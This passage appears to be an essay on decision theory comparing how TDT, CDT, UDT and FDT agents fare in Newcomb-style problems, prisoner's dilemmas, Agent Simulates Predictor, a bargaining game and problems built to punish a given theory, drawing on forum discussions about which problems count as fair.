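The size of the gap also depends on what the players know. Suppose the predictor told both the player and the simulated agent the result of the toss. TDT agents would then take both boxes on heads, knowing that the opaque one was empty, and would average $500,500. CDT agents would still average $500 more.

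TDT agents can fall behind in the same way in a problem with no predictor and no named theory. In the prisoner's dilemma that Soares and Fallenstein use, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose strangers meet at random and cannot tell who follows which theory. A share *t* follow TDT, and the rest follow CDT and defect. TDT agents treat their choices as tied to one another, so they compare an average of 2*t* for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperate if *t* is above one half. The CDT agents then average 3*t* + (1 − *t*) = 1 + 2*t*, which is 1 more than the TDT agents get.

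A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* lists prisoner's dilemmas among the uncontroversially fair problems, and nobody designed this one to punish any agent. CDT agents do well in it because most of the agents they meet cooperate. If 90% of the population follows TDT, TDT agents average 1.8 and CDT agents average 2.8. TDT agents could close that gap by defecting, but then everyone would get 1.

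### A predictor weaker than the agent

Agent Simulates Predictor is Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the player. The predictor can't simulate the player, so it relies on a general understanding of how the player makes decisions. The player is a UDT agent that can fully simulate the predictor.

The agent's extra power hurts it. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns the prediction. It then treats the prediction as fixed and takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more whatever the prediction was. The predictor can't run the agent, but this argument is short enough for it to follow, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A simpler agent that took only the opaque box, without investigating, would get $1,000,000 if the predictor could foresee that choice.

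Proof searches make the argument exact. Let the agent search all the proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), looking for an act that yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000. Let the predictor search proofs up to some large fixed length in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA proves only truths. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can establish its result by working through it step by step. There are two possibilities:

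- If the opaque box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. The agent looks for that amount first, so it takes both.
- If the opaque box is empty, the best amount the agent can find a proof for is $1,000, from taking both. It takes both again.

ZFC can prove all of this, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

If we swap the two searches, so that the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses PA, the agent takes one box and gets the million. ZFC can prove that the predictor's PA proofs are trustworthy, and therefore that the box is full if and only if the agent takes one box. So computing power is only part of the trouble in the original arrangement. The agent there uses PA, which cannot prove that ZFC is reliable, and one could argue that an agent with no grounds for trusting the predictor is right to take both boxes.

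Whether the problem is fair depends on what the predictor does with agents it cannot follow. Suppose it fills the opaque box only when it can establish that the agent will take one box:

| | Take the opaque box only | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent simple enough to foresee | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent too complicated to foresee | $0 | $1,000 |

Two agents that both take one box can now get different amounts, so the problem is not decision-determined. The complicated agent has its own row of payoffs, as TDT agents did in Discrimination. Those TDT agents could not leave their row by deciding differently, but an agent here has some control over how complicated its deliberation is. It could decide to take one box before it starts to simulate the predictor.

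The agent might also do better by supposing something different. Under FDT, an agent supposes that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. Schwarz asks why the agent could not instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", an ordinary claim that could be true. In Agent Simulates Predictor, many agents who take one box are simple and find a million in it, so this supposition could favour taking one box. But an agent that remembers how complicated it is will place itself in the bottom row, where taking one box yields nothing.

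People who have worked on Agent Simulates Predictor disagree about whether it is fair. Chris Leong accepts that Newcomb's problem is fair, because only the decision matters to the prediction, but he doubts that Agent Simulates Predictor is, because the complexity of the algorithm matters too. Slepnev leans the same way. He has defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, using one-player games, programs with a halting oracle and formulas of provability logic. Agent Simulates Predictor doesn't fit any of the three, and he has not found such a class for ordinary programs.

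Jessica Taylor points out that some formal definitions of fairness do include Newcomb's problem. In a long series of rounds where the predictor learns from all the earlier ones, it will eventually expect one-boxing from any agent that keeps taking one box, whatever the agent's code. If the predictor took 100 rounds to learn this, a one-boxer would give up $100,000 in those rounds and more than recover it in the next. But a predictor with no earlier rounds to learn from, real or imagined, still has to judge the agent by its code.

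Wei Dai uses a different test, under which a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. Dai describes Drescher's problem as a simplified version of a bargaining game, and bargaining happens in real life.

### Writing down a nine

In a game described by Soares and Fallenstein, a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the person perfectly. The person knows only that the agent is a powerful predictor, and writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1.

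The agent writes 1, since no other number earns it anything, so the person gets $9 and the agent gets $1. Writing 10 would be riskier for the person, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that an agent can lose by being better at prediction.

The agent could write 5 no matter what it foresees. That would cost it $1 against a person who writes 9 anyway, but a person who expected a 5 would write 5 too. If a share *s* of people would expect the 5 and the rest would write 9, this agent averages 5*s* dollars, which is more than the accommodating agent's $1 when *s* is above 20%.

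But if both players write 9, neither gets anything. Suppose a share *f* of players adjust to whatever they foresee, the rest always write 9, and two adjusters who meet split the money evenly. Players who write 9 then average 9*f* dollars, and adjusters average 5*f* + (1 − *f*) = 1 + 4*f*. Writing 9 therefore earns more only while more than 20% of players adjust. A program that can only write 9 may earn more than a sophisticated one in one population and less in another.

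### The problems an agent will probably meet

At the end of *Problematic Problems for TDT*, drnickbone asks whether predictors are more likely to give agents Newcomb's problem and prisoner's dilemmas than problems that punish TDT. One commenter thinks this matters more than whether the problems are fair. Another would rank theories without such problems, unless agents are particularly likely to face the version that names a given theory.

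Dai also argues that we want a theory that makes the best trade-offs over the problems that we or our AIs will actually face. Dai thinks Agent Simulates Predictor can be solved, and that defining a class of fair problems that leaves it out looks like a way to justify not solving it.

Leong suspects that a theory that does well on problems like this one must do badly on others. Dai replies that if one theory handles these problems and another handles the rest, a third procedure could work out which kind of problem it faces and apply the right theory.

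The combination would help, but the theorem about evil problems still applies to it, as it does to any procedure of the kind Fallenstein defined. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the thought needed to work out what kind of problem it faces may also make the agent too complicated to predict, so this step would have to take little computation.

Leong also defends studying fair classes because thinking about one led to CDT and thinking about another led to TDT. Building algorithms that cope with an unfair world is separate work, and Leong expects insights from both kinds of work. Fallenstein's positive theorem supports Leong's defence, since its proof needs an exact condition on the problems, which a list of likely situations would not supply.

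Another difficulty is that nobody knows which problems are coming. The commenter who preferred drnickbone's last question concludes that, because we may know more later, we should avoid committing ourselves or our agents to a formal theory now and make sure that we can all go on reasoning about decision theory.

### The cost of being a popular target

Suppose, though, that we did know the frequencies and had to choose between adopting TDT and adopting CDT. An agent will face Newcomb's problem most of the time, but in a share *q* of cases it will face a problem aimed at TDT. In Newcomb's problem, TDT agents are $999,000 better off. If they fall behind by *L* in the problem aimed at them, TDT is the better theory to adopt as long as

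(1 − *q*) × $999,000 > *q* × *L*.

In drnickbone's Problem 1, *L* is $1,000, so TDT does better as long as fewer than 99.9% of the problems target it. In the ten-box problem, TDT agents average $100,000 and other agents can get $1,000,000, so *L* is $900,000. TDT then does better only if fewer than about 52.6% of the problems target it.

Penalties would have to be very common to make CDT the better choice here. Much rarer penalties could matter in a choice between two versions of one theory, because anyone who designs an environment to exploit a procedure has reason to pick a widely used one. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagines an off-the-shelf trading program with hundreds or thousands of near-identical copies active in the market. A rival could buy one copy, run it to find out what the others were about to do, and trade against them all.

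Suppose two versions of a procedure, T and T′, both get $1,000,000 in ordinary problems, and 90% of all agents run T while 1% run T′. One problem in ten is a ten-box problem, and the chance that its designer targets a given procedure equals the share of agents that run it. T is therefore the target in 9% of all problems and loses $900,000 each time, which costs it an average of $81,000 per problem. T′ is the target in only 0.1% of problems, which costs it an average of $900. An agent that switched from T to T′ would gain an average of $80,100 per problem. But if everyone switched, T′ would be the target of every ten-box problem, and its average cost would rise to $90,000.

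This is a good reason to run an uncommon program, but hardly a criticism of the choices T makes. In a ten-box problem that names T, the best T can do is choose at random and win 10% of the time, however often such problems occur. Their frequency affects only how much T loses from this disadvantage over a lifetime.

CDT can recommend an action and also recommend building agents that won't take it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a blackmailer who can release a computer virus that will cost both sides $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The blackmailer predicts perfectly and releases the virus only if the agent is going to pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, which saves $50 million. But CDT also recommends building agents that refuse, because the blackmailer won't release the virus against them.

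Frequencies affect only which agent to build. Suppose a share *b* of blackmailers release the virus whatever they predict. An agent that pays loses $100 million to every blackmailer it meets. An agent that refuses loses an average of *b* × $150 million, so it is better to build if *b* is below two-thirds. For a CDT agent that already faces the virus, paying saves $50 million whatever *b* is.

A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* thinks this distinction explains the whole dispute over Newcomb's problem. On this account, CDT is about which act is most rational in a particular situation, while FDT and UDT are about which algorithm is most rational across all situations. Supporters of UDT would not accept such a clean division. Soares and Fallenstein hold that an agent should do what it would have committed itself to doing, so which policy has the best results is directly relevant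 to what the agent should do now.

An example from the same discussion combines two problems. The first is a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in one box and possibly $1,000 in the other. In the second, a predictor pays $1 billion to anyone who would take both boxes in the first. A simulated FDT agent that sees the first problem can't tell which of the two its answer will affect. Taking one box gains $999 if the answer is for the first problem, and taking both gains $1 billion if it is for the second. Taking both is therefore better once the chance that the answer is for the second problem exceeds about one in a million. FDT's answer to the first problem thus depends on which other problems the agent's answer might affect and how likely each one is.
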